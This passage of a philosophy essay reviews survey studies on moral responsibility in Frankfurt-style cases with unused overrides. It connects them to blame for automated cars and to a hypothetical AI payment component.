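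After excluding the one person in eight who thought that the scientists had to interfere, Hannikainen and colleagues had 2,525 sets of answers. In 82 percent of them, the participant said that Martin acted freely. On seven-point scales, ratings averaged 5.90 for Martin's blame and 5.00 for how much control he had over killing Adam. Fischer would say that Martin had control *of* the killing but not control *over* it, so most people evidently don't use "over" as he does.

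People in Asia blamed Martin less than people in Europe, the Middle East or the Americas did, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The overall average was 5.90, so the Asian average was still well above the middle of the scale.

This is the largest study of an unused override, but its story is a poor test of PAP. The scientists wait for Martin to make up his mind, so he could have decided to spare Adam. That decision would have been voluntary, unlike the involuntary brain pattern in Fischer's voting case. A defender of PAP can therefore say that Martin is to blame because he could have decided otherwise. The researchers also didn't ask people whether Martin had an alternative. The survey shows that people in many countries blame someone when an override exists but is not used, but it doesn't show whether they would still blame him if the override had also prevented him from deciding otherwise.

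The other participants read about Bill, who lives in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. He plants a bomb that kills his wife and children. Participants gave Bill an average blame rating of 4.67, and only 47 percent said that he acted freely. People in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East blamed Martin more than Bill, while people in most of the Asian countries blamed the two men about equally.

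Hannikainen and colleagues think that judgments in the first three regions depend on whether a person is the ultimate source of an act. They suggest that people in Asia pay more attention to the pressures of a situation, and so see Martin and Bill as similar. But the stories also differ in length and in the killers' motives, and nearly a third of the people who read Bill's story denied that earlier events had brought about the murder, although in the story they had. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best. If it holds up, Fischer can't assume that people who hold someone responsible despite an unused override will also do so despite determinism.

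### Wanting to do what one has to do

Earlier experiments looked at pressure that actually acts on a person. In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) told students about another Bill, who learns on holiday that his friend Frank is sleeping with his wife. In some versions Bill decides to kill Frank, and in others he decides to forgive them both. Hijackers then seize the plane home and order Bill to shoot Frank, which he does, either gladly or with horror.

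The pressure on Bill also varied. In the mildest version, there are three distracted hijackers, and Bill has some chance of resisting. In a harsher version, there are eight, and they will kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if Bill refuses. In the most extreme version, they inject Bill with a "compliance drug", and he watches his own hand fire the gun.

In the first experiment, 72 students rated the statement "Bill is responsible for Frank's death" from 1 to 7. In the second, which added the drug, 48 students rated the same statement. Another 48 students, who read versions that left out what Bill wanted, rated how free he was to do something else.

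| Pressure on Bill | Responsibility if he wants to kill Frank | Responsibility if he does not | Freedom to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hijackers | 5.49 | 4.38 | 5.21 |
| Eight hijackers | 4.81 | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Compliance drug | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.98 |

The eight hijackers put the willing Bill in much the same position as Frankfurt's reasonable Jones, who acts on his own decision and not because of the threat. The two cases don't match perfectly, because the hijackers also gave Bill the gun and the opportunity. The students' ratings fit Frankfurt's verdict fairly well, since they excused the horrified Bill much more than the willing one, though both faced the same threat.

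The drug, by contrast, has taken over Bill's body, so Fischer and Ravizza would say that he does not guide the shot, whatever he wants. Yet students still rated the willing Bill one point more responsible than the unwilling one. Woolfolk and colleagues allow that students may have been holding him responsible for his desire, which was still his own. The one-point difference is weak evidence, because both averages are below the middle of the scale and only about eight students read each version in the second experiment. But it suggests that if Ana's component forced through a payment she was hoping to make, some people would hold her partly responsible for it.

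### Saving a child and failing to save one

Levy argues that we treat idle helpers and idle overriders inconsistently. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, reply that he is comparing Jillian's failure to save a child with an action by Jones. They propose a fairer comparison, in which Jillian has no phobia and decides not to save the child. In one version nobody is monitoring her, and in the other an intervener would have stopped her from deciding to help. Cova and Naar think she is responsible for failing to save the child only in the first version. If so, idle overriders matter when we judge failures, just as idle helpers do, and there is no inconsistency.

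They report their own reactions rather than survey results. In *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Cova (2017) gave 295 Americans one of six stories about John, who sees a child drowning. Participants rated several statements from 1 to 7, including that John was morally responsible for the child's death (or survival), that he "could have done otherwise", and that he could have saved the child (or let the child drown).

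| What John does | Obstacle to doing otherwise | Responsible | Could have done otherwise | Could have saved the child, or let the child drown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on | None | 5.67 | 6.54 | 6.37 |
| Walks on | Sharks in the water | 4.34 | 5.97 | 3.40 |
| Walks on | Sharks that an observer would release | 5.24 | 5.98 | 4.45 |
| Walks on | Observer who would stop him from deciding to help | 4.75 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
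| Saves the child | None | 5.53 | 5.92 | 5.89 |
| Saves the child | Neuroscientist who would make him help | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.45 |

The fourth story closely resembles Cova and Naar's second version. Adding the idle observer lowered the rating of John's responsibility for the death from 5.67 to 4.75, the direction they would predict. But 4.75 is still on the "responsible" side of the scale, so the observer's presence seems to excuse John partially at most. Cova's own opinion had also shifted. In the 2017 paper, he leans towards saying that this John *does* fail to save the child.

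The unused override didn't lower John's rating when he saved the child. This looks a little like the asymmetry between acts and omissions that Sartorio defends. But saving the child is a good act and failing to save the child is a bad omission, so the pattern might instead reflect a difference between praise and blame. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need stories about harmful acts and harmless omissions, such as the thug who decides not to rob the old man.

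The last two columns show a problem with the phrase "could have done otherwise". People who read about the sharks mostly agreed that John could have done otherwise (5.97), but tended to deny that he could have saved the child (3.40). Presumably they thought he could at least have tried. Even in the two stories where an intervener controls John's decision, people on average answered that he could have done otherwise. Cova concludes that many people had not fully understood the stories. Some may have meant that John would have acted differently in other circumstances. In a 2004 survey that Cova and Kitano describe, 62 percent of 96 people said this was what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise".

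Cova therefore puts less weight on the averages than on what predicted people's verdicts. The best predictor by far was whether they thought John's behaviour explained what happened to the child. Whether they thought John had an alternative was the weakest of the three predictors Cova tested, though it still had some predictive value. This fits Frankfurt's idea that responsibility depends on what explains an act. But it is only a correlation, and people who already blamed John may have been more willing to say that the child drowned because of him.

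### Does it matter what most people think?

These surveys test whether Frankfurt's reaction is widely shared, but even a widely shared reaction can be wrong. Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* distinguishes three views of what intuitions can contribute. The first is that they only settle who has the burden of proof. The second is that they are evidence that later arguments can outweigh. The third and strongest is that they help to fix what "free will" means, so no adequate theory could ignore them.

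Even the weakest of these is a problem for defenders of PAP who appeal to common sense. If nine in ten people who accept that Jones had no alternative still hold him responsible, common sense supports PAP less than those defenders suppose.

But nobody in the car-theft study had to say whether they accepted PAP itself, and people often answer general questions differently from questions about a particular crime. In a 2007 study by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, 86 percent denied that anyone in a deterministic universe could be morally responsible. Yet among those who read about a man in that universe who burned his family to death, 72 percent said he was fully responsible. People might likewise endorse PAP in general but not apply it when judging Jones.

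Ota (2021) notes that some philosophers think such findings have no philosophical significance, because intuitive judgements have never served as evidence in philosophy. That seems too strong, since Cova's direct argument against PAP starts from the judgement that Jones is responsible. But we can't learn from a survey whether Frankfurt had a good reason for that judgement.

### When the standby should have acted

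Popular opinion has a more direct effect in court, where jurors may decide who was at fault in a crash. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to allocate blame in cases where a car had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine.

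In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby wrongly took over. People then put more of the blame on the standby, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. When one of the two was a machine, people blamed it less than they otherwise would have. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would therefore be too lenient about faulty automation, and suggest that governments set the safety standards for these cars.

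In the second kind of story, the unused override would have prevented the outcome, whereas Black's device would have guaranteed it. This override is closer to a component sold as a safeguard against overpayment that lets a padded bill through. If people react to both kinds of story in the same way, they will blame Ana for missing the duplicate charge and blame the component less. This would be a mistake if it also led them to overlook the designers who never tested the component.

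None of these experiments involved an AI system that could redirect its user's reasoning. The closest evidence about Ana's original component comes from the stories about Jones and John, and it suggests that most people would hold her responsible for approving the roofers' bill. They might be slightly less inclined to hold her responsible for failing to refuse it. But Jones and John each faced an override only once, while Ana's is there every day. Cova and Naar suspect that a device that accompanies someone for most of her life would change what we say about her general abilities. It might also change people's judgments of her responsibility.
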